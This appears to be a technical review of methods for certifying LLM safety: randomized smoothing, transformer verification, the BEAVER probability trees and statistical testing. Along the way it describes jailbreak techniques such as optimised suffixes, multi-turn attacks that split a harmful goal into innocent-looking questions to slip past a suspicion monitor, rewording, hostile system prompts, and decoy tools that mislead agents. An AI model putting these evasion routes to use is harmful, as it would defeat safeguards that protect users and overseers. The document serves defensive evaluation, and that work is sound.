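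A certificate that counts tokens treats every replacement as equally serious, whether "film" becomes "movie" or "grenade". *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, a 2026 ICML paper, also measures the size of each change. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and tokens with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. The method selects random subsets of tokens and adds random noise to the embeddings. Its certificate depends on both how many tokens the attacker changes and how far their embeddings move. To cover suffixes, the defender pads the prompt with dummy tokens that the suffix then replaces, so the guarantee applies only at a fixed length. The finer measure helps most against slight edits such as near-synonyms, because an attacker who can choose any token has no reason to stay close to the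 original.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), an AAAI conference paper, uses synonyms as the noise so that the altered copies still read like sentences. A language model first reduces the prompt to its most important words. The software then swaps random words for synonyms, discards copies whose meaning differs from that of the largest group, and takes a vote. The bound multiplies the usual shift in the vote by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that represents how reliably the swaps preserve meaning.

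Whether a certificate exists can depend on the value of $\gamma$. If the software swaps two words in a five-word sentence and $\gamma = 1$, an attacker who changes one word can shift the vote by up to 0.6. The winning label would then need a lead of 1.2, which is impossible. With $\gamma = 0.4$, it needs a lead of only 0.48. But a value below 1 is justified only if it holds for every prompt an attacker could write within the radius.

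Even $\gamma = 1$ is doubtful with synonyms. The masking proof works because the masked text doesn't depend on what the hidden token was. A synonym depends on the word it replaces, so the attacker's word and the original word lead to different noisy texts. The radius also counts changes to the shortened prompt, but a single new word in the full prompt could alter which words the language model keeps. I would therefore treat CluCERT's radii as estimates of robustness.

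In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune Llama-3-8B to judge a prompt from a random subset of its tokens, then take a vote over such subsets. With 70% of the tokens kept, they report an average certified radius of 14.6 against optimised suffixes.

That radius doesn't follow from the paper's proof. Let $\rho$ be the chance that a random subset contains none of the changed tokens. The theorem requires the winning label to lead by more than $1-2\rho$, but the proof gives $2(1-\rho)$, which is the correct condition. When each subset contains 70% of the tokens, a single changed token gives $\rho = 0.3$ and a required lead of 1.4. The lead can't exceed 1, so the method certifies no changes at all. Even the mistaken formula allows at most seven changed tokens with the paper's 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence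 level.

The correct formula can certify changes if the model sees far fewer tokens. With 10% of the tokens visible, it certifies up to six changes, about as many as in the first example above, but the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, falls from 67.9% to 34.2%. The attack measurements don't depend on the theorem. With 70% of the tokens visible, the success rate of an optimised-suffix attack fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

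### Guarantees over a whole conversation

A jailbreak can also build up over several messages, each harmless by itself. If a model stays safe in each turn with probability at least $q$, whatever happened in earlier turns, it stays safe for $k$ turns with probability at least $q^k$. For $q = 0.95$, this bound is about 60% over ten turns and 8% over fifty.

In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) try to improve on this by sorting conversations into clusters and estimating safety separately within each cluster and for moves between clusters. In their example with $q = 0.9$ and 20 turns, the bound rises from 0.12 to 0.24 if the conversation changes cluster no more than three times, though an attacker can influence how often it does.

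They also define "safety persistence", which means that on each turn, with probability at least $b$, the conversation stays safe and keeps most of its distance from the unsafe region. This gives a bound of $b^k$. They describe this as an improvement whenever $b$ is larger than $q$, but $b$ can never be larger than the worst-case value of $q$, because keeping a distance is an extra condition on top of staying safe. They estimate $b$ at 0.79 and $q$ at 0.78 for Llama 2, and $b$ can only come out higher because of estimation error.

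Liu and colleagues report a lower bound on the probability that GPT-4o stays safe of 0.55 over five turns and 0.32 over ten, against an attacker who may make up to five character edits to a reference message in each turn. A bound of 0.55 would still permit a harmful reply in almost half of all five-turn conversations. The bound is also an estimate rather than a proven worst case. The formula requires the lowest safety probability over every conversation in a cluster and every permitted edit, but the experiments estimate this minimum from 100 samples per cluster, which can easily miss a single successful edit.

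In scripted conversations that moved step by step towards a harmful request, GPT-4o stayed safe through all five turns 78% of the time. This is above the bound, but the scripts followed fixed templates, and a real attacker would react to the model's answers.

Pratap and colleagues tested another kind of guarantee for conversations. Their monitor adds up suspicion scores turn by turn and stops the conversation when the total gets too high. A classical theorem shows that this rule detects a change about as fast as possible in the worst case, for a given rate of false alarms, if the scores rise on average once the attack begins. The monitor missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks. When attackers split a harmful goal into innocent-looking questions, the scores didn't rise, so the theorem's condition failed.

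### Rewording a request

The most serious objection to these certificates is that people rarely rephrase a request by changing two tokens. Someone who wants a phishing email can ask for "a note from the bank that gets customers to confirm their password". That request shares almost no words with "Write a phishing email", so even a radius of 14 would not cover it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of change in meaning, and their certificates do not cover long handwritten jailbreaks.

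Random noise can even help such attacks. When Chen and colleagues tested an attack that uses long, natural-looking text, Vicuna refused 66% of the prompts without a defence, but only 30% with random masking and 16% with random replacement. Pratap and colleagues likewise found that SmoothLLM's character changes raised the success rate of the handwritten jailbreaks they collected. The noise probably damages the cues a model uses to recognise a harmful request, but leaves enough of a long prompt for the model to follow.

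Semantic smoothing responds most directly to the objection. Instead of adding character noise, it paraphrases, summarises or translates the prompt, or corrects its spelling, which should keep the meaning, and then takes a vote over the responses. According to Pratap and colleagues, its developers reported strong results against three automated attacks with little loss in ordinary performance, but they made no formal claim.

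A proof would be difficult for paraphrases written by a language model. The basic bound depends on calculating how often two prompts turn into the same masked text. Nobody can calculate how often two prompts turn into the same paraphrase for every wording an attacker might choose. A faithful paraphrase also tends to preserve what makes a handwritten jailbreak work, such as a role-play.

Developers can instead train the filter to ignore wording. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes a way to do this for filters that check a model's answers. A language model paraphrases each answer, a judge keeps only the paraphrases with the same meaning, and training pushes the filter to give them all similar scores. This may well reduce errors on reworded text, but it covers only the kinds of paraphrase that the language model produces and the judge accepts.

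*Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) directly certifies the robustness of image models to changes in meaning, using random noise shaped to follow the directions in which similar data vary. In tests on image tasks and on matching images with text, this gave stronger guarantees along meaningful directions than ordinary smoothing did. A similar certificate for prompts would need an encoder that places different wordings of a request close together. The encoder would need its own guarantee, because an attacker could search for a harmful rewording that it places far from the original.

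## Direct computation of what a model can output

A researcher who has a model's weights can calculate what the model does instead of testing it on samples. Some calculations establish limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs, but so far they have worked only for small transformers (the type of network behind current language models). Others add up the probabilities of a model's responses to a single prompt. These run on models with 70 billion parameters, but the results apply only to that prompt.

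### Limits on the output over a region of inputs

A network works on token embeddings, so a verifier starts with a region of embeddings, such as every point within a small distance of one word's embedding. It then computes, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each neuron can take for inputs in that region. If the correct label's score stays above all the others in the last layer, no point in the region can change the label.

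The simplest ranges are intervals. Suppose an input $x$ lies between 0 and 1, and one neuron computes $x$ while another computes $1-x$. Both results lie between 0 and 1. If a third neuron adds them, interval arithmetic gives a range from 0 to 2, although the sum is always 1, because intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same $x$. Linear bounds preserve this dependence by expressing each neuron's limits as formulas in the inputs, so $x + (1-x)$ simplifies to 1.

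Linear bounds are exact only where the network is linear. Many networks use the function $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which has a bend at zero. When $z$ can have either sign, the verifier encloses the bend between two straight lines, and the gap between the lines introduces an error that carries into the bounds for later layers.

Attention, the step in which a transformer mixes information between tokens, adds larger errors. For each pair of tokens, the model multiplies a "query" by a "key", number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, which the model uses to average information from the tokens.

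For a product $qk$, where $q$ and $k$ both lie between −1 and 1, $q - k + 1$ is a valid linear upper bound. It is exact at $q = k = 1$, but at $q = 1$, $k = -1$ it gives 3, although the product is −1. Another valid bound, $k - q + 1$, is exact at that second point but gives 3 at $q = -1$, $k = 1$, where the product is also −1. Using the smaller of the two bounds at each point would be more accurate, but the result isn't linear, and splitting into cases according to which bound is smaller for every product makes the number of cases grow exponentially.

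Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, take a weighted average of the two bounds. Any such average is still a valid bound, so their tool, BuFFeT, can search for the weights that give the best final result. They ran 1,400 verification tasks on ten small models that classify reviews as positive or negative, letting one word's embedding move in each task. Averaging helped little on one-layer models, but on six-layer models the certified distance was up to 3.6 times that of the earlier method, which shows that much of the earlier method's imprecision came from loose bounds compounding through the layers.

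Softmax is hard to bound for a different reason, because every weight depends on every score. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives an exact way to find the lowest possible weighted average of the tokens' values when the verifier knows only an interval for each score. The minimum comes from giving the tokens with the smallest values their highest scores and all other tokens their lowest. Once $K$ tokens are sorted by value, there are only $K+1$ ways to split them into these two groups, so the verifier can try them all. For two tokens whose values are 0 and 1 and whose scores both lie between −1 and 1, the lowest possible average is about 0.12.

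They tested this on tiny image classifiers that tell a handwritten 0 from a 1. The share of correctly classified images with a certificate fell quickly as the permitted change to each pixel grew:

| Permitted change per pixel | Earlier linear bounds | With exact softmax step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also prove that no valid method can do better at this step if it knows only the score intervals. Slack remains because treating the scores as independent allows combinations that no real input produces, and because the worst cases for different tokens may require different inputs.

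These errors compound with depth. If each layer made the ranges 1.5 times as wide as they should be, they would be about 11 times as wide after six layers and more than 100 trillion times as wide after 80. According to *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024), interval bounds typically can't certify anything useful for networks with more than about ten layers.

### Why exact answers are expensive

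An exact method would have no slack, but it may have to examine a huge number of cases. Each ReLU neuron whose input can be positive or negative can double the number of linear pieces in the network, so 100 such neurons can give $2^{100}$ combinations. Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so an efficient method for it would also give an efficient way to solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

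The link to puzzles is quite direct, because a small network can represent a logic puzzle. Let each input range from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For the condition "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", the network computes

$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - a - b - (1-c))$$

When every input is 0 or 1, this equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. For each input $x$, the network also subtracts $x - \max(0, 2x-1)$, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. With $m$ conditions, the total can reach $m$ only if some choice of true and false for the inputs satisfies all of them. A verifier that could always decide whether the output can reach $m$ would therefore solve the puzzle.

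In practice, exact verifiers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases, bounds each case and splits again where the bounds are too loose. This can take a very long time even for tiny models. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi gave a branch-and-bound verifier ten minutes per input on one attention block with four tokens, and it certified 50.0% of the inputs. Their own method certified 62.5%, taking a fraction of a second per input. Softmax also curves everywhere, so the problem stays nonlinear even after the verifier fixes the state of every ReLU neuron.

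Verifiers can therefore handle only small models. In the work up to 2023 that Casadio and colleagues surveyed, deterministic proofs had reached text models with about a million parameters, about 1/70,000 the size of a 70-billion-parameter chatbot. Randomized smoothing had reached models with about a billion parameters. BuFFeT's largest test models in 2026 were six-layer transformers and TinyBERT, a compressed four-layer language model.

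### Regions that contain few real sentences

Even a successful proof may cover very few sentences. Every point near an image's pixel values is another image, but most points near a sentence's embedding don't correspond to any sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this problem the embedding gap. They found that smaller regions are easier to verify but contain fewer embeddings of new sentences with the same meaning.

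A region can also contain the wrong sentences. Casadio and colleagues wanted to guarantee that a classifier recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. They used a language model to rephrase such questions, but one rephrasing instead asked whether the listener enjoys conversation. If a region contained that sentence, a proof that the classifier treats everything in the region alike would be harmful. Drawing boxes around the embeddings of suitable rephrasings made the regions easier to verify and more likely to contain relevant sentences. However, the verified networks had only about 10,000 parameters and took their embeddings from a separate, unverified model.

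Certifying a model against jailbreaks requires a region much larger than a small ball around one word, because an attacker who appends 20 tokens can choose any token for each position and the region must contain every choice. Given how quickly the certified rates above fall, these methods are unlikely to certify such a region for a current chatbot soon.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the model

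The bounds so far rely on a network's general architecture. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a particular set of weights carries out. A correct explanation could make a proof much shorter by showing which cases the verifier can skip.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this idea on 151 one-layer transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the models pay about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the next smaller one, and copy what they attend to. They then wrote programs that compute a guaranteed lower limit on a model's accuracy over all possible inputs, using more or less of this explanation:

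| Proof method | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the explanation to skip most of those too | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method cuts the work by a factor of about four million and loses less than five percentage points. It works because, in a transformer this simple, correct answers on the simpler sequences imply correct answers on the mixed ones. The shorter proofs lose much more, because the explanation is only approximately true and the proof must assume the worst case for whatever it leaves out.

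These leftovers are a serious problem for larger models. In the trained models, one simple pattern accounts for almost all of the attention scores and is about 620 times stronger than the next. But the scores come from multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftovers combined in the worst way, their upper limit on the error was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't accumulate. If so, a proof has to allow for an accumulation that doesn't happen, which already made some proofs for a one-layer model useless.

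Later work has used such proofs mainly to test explanations. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), an accurate and simple explanation should give a tight limit from a proof that takes little compute. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied this to networks trained on operations from group theory, which generalise arithmetic such as adding hours on a clock. The proofs supported the proposed explanation for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks without a useful limit did not fit the explanation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural-network verifiers to find circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour, and to prove that a circuit agrees with the full model across a region of inputs. Its experiments are on vision models.

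The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, no longer requires that people understand the explanation. In its *Competing with sampling*, an explanation may be as large and unreadable as the network itself, provided that an algorithm can use it to estimate the network's average output. The goal is to match the accuracy of random sampling with the same amount of computation. That would give an estimate, not a sound bound, and even this is hard. The center's *AlgZoo*, a 2026 collection of tiny networks for this research, includes one with 432 parameters for which matching random sampling would be a "major research breakthrough".

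Gross and colleagues could also write down the correct answer to every input. A compact proof of a chatbot's safety would need a way to judge whether its outputs are safe, as well as an explanation of the model.

### Adding up the responses to one prompt

If the prompt is fixed, a verifier does not need to bound anything inside the network. It can run the model on the prompt, then on the prompt plus each likely first token, and so on, reading the token probabilities each time. BEAVER organises these runs as a tree of partial responses and multiplies the probabilities along each branch.

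Suppose a customer asks the phone company's chatbot for a refund, and the judge objects only to insults. One forward pass, meaning one run of the model, gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens:

| Forward pass on | Probability of getting there | Result | Bounds on a safe reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | 1.00 | "Sorry" 0.60, "No" 0.40 | 0 to 1 |
| "Sorry" | 0.60 | Always ends here; safe | 0.60 to 1 |
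| "No" | 0.40 | Ends here 0.30 (safe), "idiot" 0.08, other words 0.02 | 0.90 to 1 |
| "No idiot" | 0.08 | Always ends here; violation | 0.90 to 0.92 |

Safe replies now account for 0.90 of the probability in the tree, violations for 0.08 and unresolved branches for 0.02. The lower bound on safety is therefore 0.90. The upper bound is 0.92, because all the unresolved branches might be safe. The chance of an insult is between 8% and 10%.

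The verifier can stop at any time and still have valid bounds, because extending a branch only divides that branch's probability among its continuations, so the safe, violating and unresolved parts always sum to 1. The prompt fails if the company requires at least 95% safe replies and passes if it requires 90%. If the company requires 91%, the verifier has to resolve more of the tree to decide.

BEAVER always extends the most probable unresolved branch. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that this requires the fewest model runs to reach a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$, the largest probability that any single unresolved branch may still have. Every verifier of this type must run the model on each partial response more probable than $\epsilon$, because otherwise that branch would remain unresolved. A partial response is never more probable than its own beginning, so taking the most probable branch first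 reaches all the necessary branches before any unnecessary one. In the example, a tolerance of 0.05 requires exactly the four runs in the table.

The theorem doesn't guarantee the narrowest interval after every run. A branch with probability 0.40 might split into thousands of unlikely replies, while one with probability 0.30 might end immediately and settle 30% of the total probability. The verifier can't detect this before running the model. In tests, two other orders of exploration needed 1.3 to 2.4 times as many forward passes.

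A real vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens, so BEAVER keeps only the most likely continuations of each branch and counts the rest as unresolved. This widens the interval slightly but keeps it sound.

### Results for five open models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. A violation meant revealing an email address from a leaked corporate archive, writing C or C++ code that an automated detector rates insecure, or continuing a sentence with text that the Detoxify classifier rates toxic. Each task had 300 prompts, each combining a request with a hostile system prompt, such as an instruction to swear. The researchers called a prompt risky if the chance of a violation was above 10%.

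The table shows how many of the 300 prompts BEAVER certified as risky. The brackets give a 95% confidence lower bound on the share of the whole collection of hostile prompts that is risky.

| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 (45%) | 103 (29%) | 54 (14%) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 (43%) | 117 (33%) | 281 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 (48%) | 120 (34%) | 262 (83%) |
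| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 (47%) | 97 (27%) | 93 (26%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 (45%) | 155 (46%) | 279 (90%) |

A model's rank on one task is a weak predictor of its rank on another. Qwen3-4B has the fewest risky prompts for toxic text, but about as many as most other models for insecure code. All the figures are for models under attack and would be much too high as estimates for ordinary use.

The percentages in brackets combine a proof with a statistical step. The researchers drew the 300 prompts at random from several thousand, tried to settle each one by computation, and used the number found risky to calculate a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard range for a proportion. The lower limit holds even though some prompts stayed open, because open prompts count as not risky. The upper limit does not cap the true share, because all the open prompts could be risky, and 104 stayed open for Qwen3-4B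 on toxic text.

For comparison, Wadhwa and colleagues built a sound verifier based on sampling. It draws complete responses and adds each new one's probability to the safe or the violating total. BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on toxic text, 1.2 times as many on insecure code and about the same number on email addresses. BEAVER also used fewer forward passes on every task.

BEAVER's large advantage on toxic text probably arises because a toxic opening makes the whole response a violation, so BEAVER can classify all continuations of that opening at once. The sampling verifier has to draw each response before it can classify it.

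It is also an unusually strict way to use samples. At a 95% confidence level, six toxic responses out of 20 are enough to conclude that a prompt's true rate of toxic responses is above 10%. At 32 tokens per response, drawing those 20 takes at most 640 forward passes, about as many as BEAVER used on an average toxicity prompt. For clearly risky prompts, BEAVER's main benefit over ordinary sampling is therefore certainty rather than a large saving in computation.

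### A lower limit on harm

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, by Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, uses the same kind of tree to look for very rare harmful responses. The method adds up the probabilities of the harmful branches it finds and counts everything else as zero, so the true chance of harm can't be lower than this total.

To find harmful branches quickly, the researchers collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses to the prompt and compare the model's average internal activity on each set. The difference gives a direction associated with harm, and the search favours branches that are probable and close to that direction. If the direction is misleading, the search may find less harm, but each harmful response it adds to the total is still one the model can produce.

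In one experiment, researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, ordinary sampling produced no harmful replies, which showed only that the rate of such replies was probably below about 5%. The tree search proved that the rate was at least about 4 in 10 million. For Microsoft's Phi-4 and a similar request, the proven minimum was about 2 in 100 trillion, which is too small to matter in any real service. The search can still help developers find weaknesses. In one case, it found an odd token, "IAA", that was always among the ten most likely continuations and led to harmful replies once chosen.

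The method can prove that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe. In the refund example, it would find the insult and show that at least 8% of replies are harmful. Because it never adds up the safe replies, it gives no upper bound, and the true figure could be anywhere from 8% to 100%. A result of zero may mean that the model is harmless or that the search missed the harmful replies.

Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of the method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task for two models, with the same budget of forward passes. For insecure code, their version certified 12 prompts as risky for one model and 13 for the other, while BEAVER certified 19 and 18. For toxic text, their version certified 6 and 20, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47. The 10% threshold used in this comparison suits BEAVER. At the tolerance of 0.001 used for these tasks, BEAVER would not resolve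 a response with a one-in-a-million probability, which is the kind of response Nazeri and colleagues set out to find.

### Length, access and the judge

Long responses are the biggest obstacle for both methods. Suppose a model chooses between two equally likely words at every step. After ten steps there are 1,024 partial responses, each with a probability just under 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER would stop there, after 1,023 forward passes. If every response is longer than ten words, BEAVER's bounds would still be 0 and 1. The experiments therefore stopped responses at 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other tasks, about the length of one or two sentences.

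Even at that length, much remains unresolved. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised the average number of forward passes per prompt from about 220 to 6,100 and reduced the unresolved share from 39% to 15%. If this trend continued, reducing the unresolved share to 0.1% would take hundreds of billions of passes per prompt. BEAVER can therefore show that a hostile prompt often succeeds, but it can rarely show that harm is unlikely enough for a large service.

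Good behaviour can be hard to certify. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They sampled a chain, fixed it and computed bounds for the answer that follows. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, 301 chains on the toxicity task reached a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could certify only one of the resulting answers as safe. A model can phrase a refusal in many ways, and most phrasings were individually too unlikely for BEAVER to resolve.

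BEAVER needs the model's token probabilities, so developers can run it on their own models and outsiders can run it on open-weight models, but not on a chatbot that shows them only text. Nazeri and colleagues' search also reads the model's internal activity. BEAVER's published bounds apply at temperature 1. Small numerical differences between runs of the same model can move a borderline prompt from one category to another.

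Every bound also depends on the judge. Nazeri and colleagues counted a reply about explosives as harmful if it named any of three chemicals, and a reply about hacking Wi-Fi as harmful if it named any of three common software tools. One reply counted as harmful in the Wi-Fi test warned that hacking is illegal before naming a tool that network engineers use every day. Their method also assumes that a harmful reply stays harmful whatever follows, even a correction. BEAVER's tests judge only the first 32 tokens, so a reply that spends those tokens on warnings and then gives dangerous instructions would count as safe.

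## Statistical bounds from random testing

Random testing needs no access to a model's weights, and it works on answers of any length. Testers draw prompts at random from a defined distribution, send each one to the system and count the harmful responses. They then use standard statistics to turn the count into a distributional guarantee, such as the phone company's claim that fewer than 0.3% of its chatbot's conversations contain a harmful reply.

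### From a count to a bound

Suppose every test fails with the same unknown probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability of seeing at most $x$ failures in $n$ tests is then

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

This sum shrinks as $p$ grows, because a system that fails often is unlikely to produce a low count of failures. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound, published in 1934, is the value of $p$ at which the sum equals $\delta$. If the true failure rate is above that value, the probability of seeing $x$ or fewer failures is below $\delta$. The bound therefore falls below the true failure rate in at most a fraction $\delta$ of repeated samples.

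With no failures, only one term of the sum remains, so $(1-p)^n = \delta$ and the bound is

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1-\delta^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

If $n$ tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from $\ln(1/0.05)$, which is almost exactly 3.

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. A service used a billion times could fail a million times within that bound. One failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the bound to 0.16%, and two would raise it to 0.21%. A bound of one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures.

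Researchers often also want a lower bound, and they usually allow an error of $\delta/2$ at each end. The upper bound after a clean run is then about $3.7/n$. For 50 clean tests it is 7.1%, compared with 5.8% for the one-sided bound.

### When the judge makes mistakes

These formulas apply to the rate of failures that the judge detects. If the judge misses 20% of harmful outputs, the detected failure rate is $0.8p$. The 3,000 clean tests give an upper bound of 0.1% on $0.8p$, so the upper bound on $p$ is $0.1\%/0.8 = 0.125\%$.

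The 20% miss rate is usually estimated from a sample too. Suppose testers gave the judge 100 outputs known to be harmful and it caught 80. With 97.5% confidence, it catches at least 70.8% of such outputs. At the same confidence level, the clean run limits the rate of detected failures to 0.123%. Dividing by 0.708 gives an upper bound of about 0.17% on the overall failure rate, with 95% confidence.

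This correction assumes that the judge detects the tested model's harmful outputs as reliably as it did in the 100 examples. If most of the model's failures are in a language where the judge is less accurate, the true rate could be much higher.

False alarms don't invalidate an upper bound on the failure rate, since they only raise the measured rate. But they can make a lower bound too high, because a judge that flags 10% of harmless answers would make a perfectly safe model appear to fail 10% of the time.

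### Defining what the prompts are drawn from

The claim "the failure rate is below 0.1%" has no definite meaning without a defined distribution of prompts. Suppose the phone company's chatbot fails on 10% of questions about stolen phones and on nothing else. Its failure rate is 0.1% if such questions make up 1% of the tests, and 5% if they make up half.

One solution is to write the distribution as a program. The company could list 40 fraudulent requests, 10 customer descriptions and 5 languages, and have the program pick one of each at random and insert them into a template. Anyone could then rerun the test or argue that the probabilities are wrong. The certificate would cover the 2,000 prompts the program can produce, in the proportions it produces them.

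Gagandeep Singh's group at the University of Illinois, which also developed BEAVER, has built several certificates this way. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming language for such distributions. The programmer represents possible scenarios as a graph, whose nodes might be objects on a road or questions in a conversation. The program selects random parts of the graph, turns them into text using templates and, if necessary, passes the text to a tool that makes an image. The runs are independent, as the Clopper-Pearson formula requires.

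With this language, the researchers generated driving scenes for Qwen-VL, a model that reads images and text. For right turns in rain, they found with high confidence that at least 90% of its answers were incorrect or unsafe. They also combined random sampling of prompts with BEAVER's bounds for each prompt, and found at least a 24% chance that Qwen3-4B reveals private email information when given hostile prompts.

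### Certificates for bias, knowledge, conversations and agents

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, tested nine models for bias using pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's gender or race. Each test put the same random prefix before both prompts, and the model passed if an automated detector found no bias between its two answers. The prefixes were random tokens, a shuffled mixture of known jailbreaks, or a jailbreak with noise added to its embeddings. Each certificate covered one pair and used 50 prefixes.

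On 250 sentence openings about professions, Mistral-7B's answers were unbiased 100% of the time without a prefix, but its average bounds with the jailbreak mixtures were 22% and 42%. GPT-4 scored 99.8% without a prefix and 99.9% with one fixed jailbreak. Testing with that jailbreak alone would have missed GPT-4's weakness to the mixtures, for which its average bounds were 80% and 96%.

Fifty tests are too few to establish a low rate of bias. Even if all 50 answers are unbiased, they show only that at least 93% of answers are unbiased overall. Each certificate also has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so about a dozen of the 250 could be false. The detector is a larger problem because it agreed with human raters in only 76% of cases, so people might reach quite different figures.

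The group's knowledge certificates bound the probability that a model correctly answers a random question drawn from a knowledge graph, a network whose links represent factual relations between things such as diseases and drugs. The certificates cover general knowledge and medicine.

In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (2025), Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues certify whole conversations. They took 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, and used language models to write 100 less harmful questions around each goal. They then linked questions with related meanings in a graph. A conversation can be a series of random questions, sometimes with a jailbreak added, or a path through the graph. In an adaptive version, the next question tends to be closer to the harmful goal if the model answered the last one, and further away if it refused.

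The researchers sampled 50 conversations for each goal and each way of choosing questions. A conversation counted as a failure if GPT-4o judged that any answer revealed the harmful target. The table gives the median 95% bounds on the failure rate for the 40 cybercrime goals.

| Model | Random questions, some with jailbreaks | Adaptive questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
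| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

Nova Premier's 7.1% is the lowest upper bound possible with 50 conversations, which means the judge found no failures in the median case. For the other models, the results depend heavily on how the questions are chosen. Claude Sonnet 4 looks much safer with random questions than with adaptive ones, while the reverse is true of DeepSeek-R1. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

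Testing each question on its own would have missed much of this. For DeepSeek-R1, the certified lower bound was more than five percentage points above the single-question failure rate in 157 of 160 cybercrime cases. Models sometimes refused a question on its own but answered it after several harmless ones. Earlier answers also made vague follow-up questions easier to interpret.

*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) tests agents that pick tools from a public registry. In the main setup, a search program shortlists 10 tools from a pool of 300, and a language model chooses one after reading their descriptions. In each of ten rounds, a second language model adds five misleading tools based on the agent's previous choice. Some have labels such as "[official]" but do nothing useful, and others are near-copies of real tools. The agent passes a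 trial only if it chooses a suitable tool in all ten rounds.

After 1,000 trials, the upper bound on the pass rate was about 20% for both of these attacks. The near-copies pushed the benchmark's correct tool off the shortlist in 89% of trials. Forcing a suitable tool onto the shortlist still left the upper bound below 50%, so the language model was also choosing badly. The ten-round rule is strict, though, because if rounds were independent, an agent that had an 85% chance of choosing well in each round would pass only about 20% of trials.

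Most of the informative results from the Illinois group are upper bounds on success, which can show only that an agent is unreliable. Fifty tests can be enough to prove that a model fails often, but it takes thousands or millions to prove that failures are rare.

### RoMA and gRoMA

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators require statistical certificates. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of input variations to cover. The developer would then test the system with two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA.

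RoMA measures how a classifier handles small random changes to one input:

1. It creates many randomly altered copies of the input.
2. It runs the classifier on each copy and records the highest score of any wrong label.
3. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, it applies a mathematical transformation and checks again.
4. It uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong label's score would cross a chosen threshold.

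gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one category and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, to add a margin of error.

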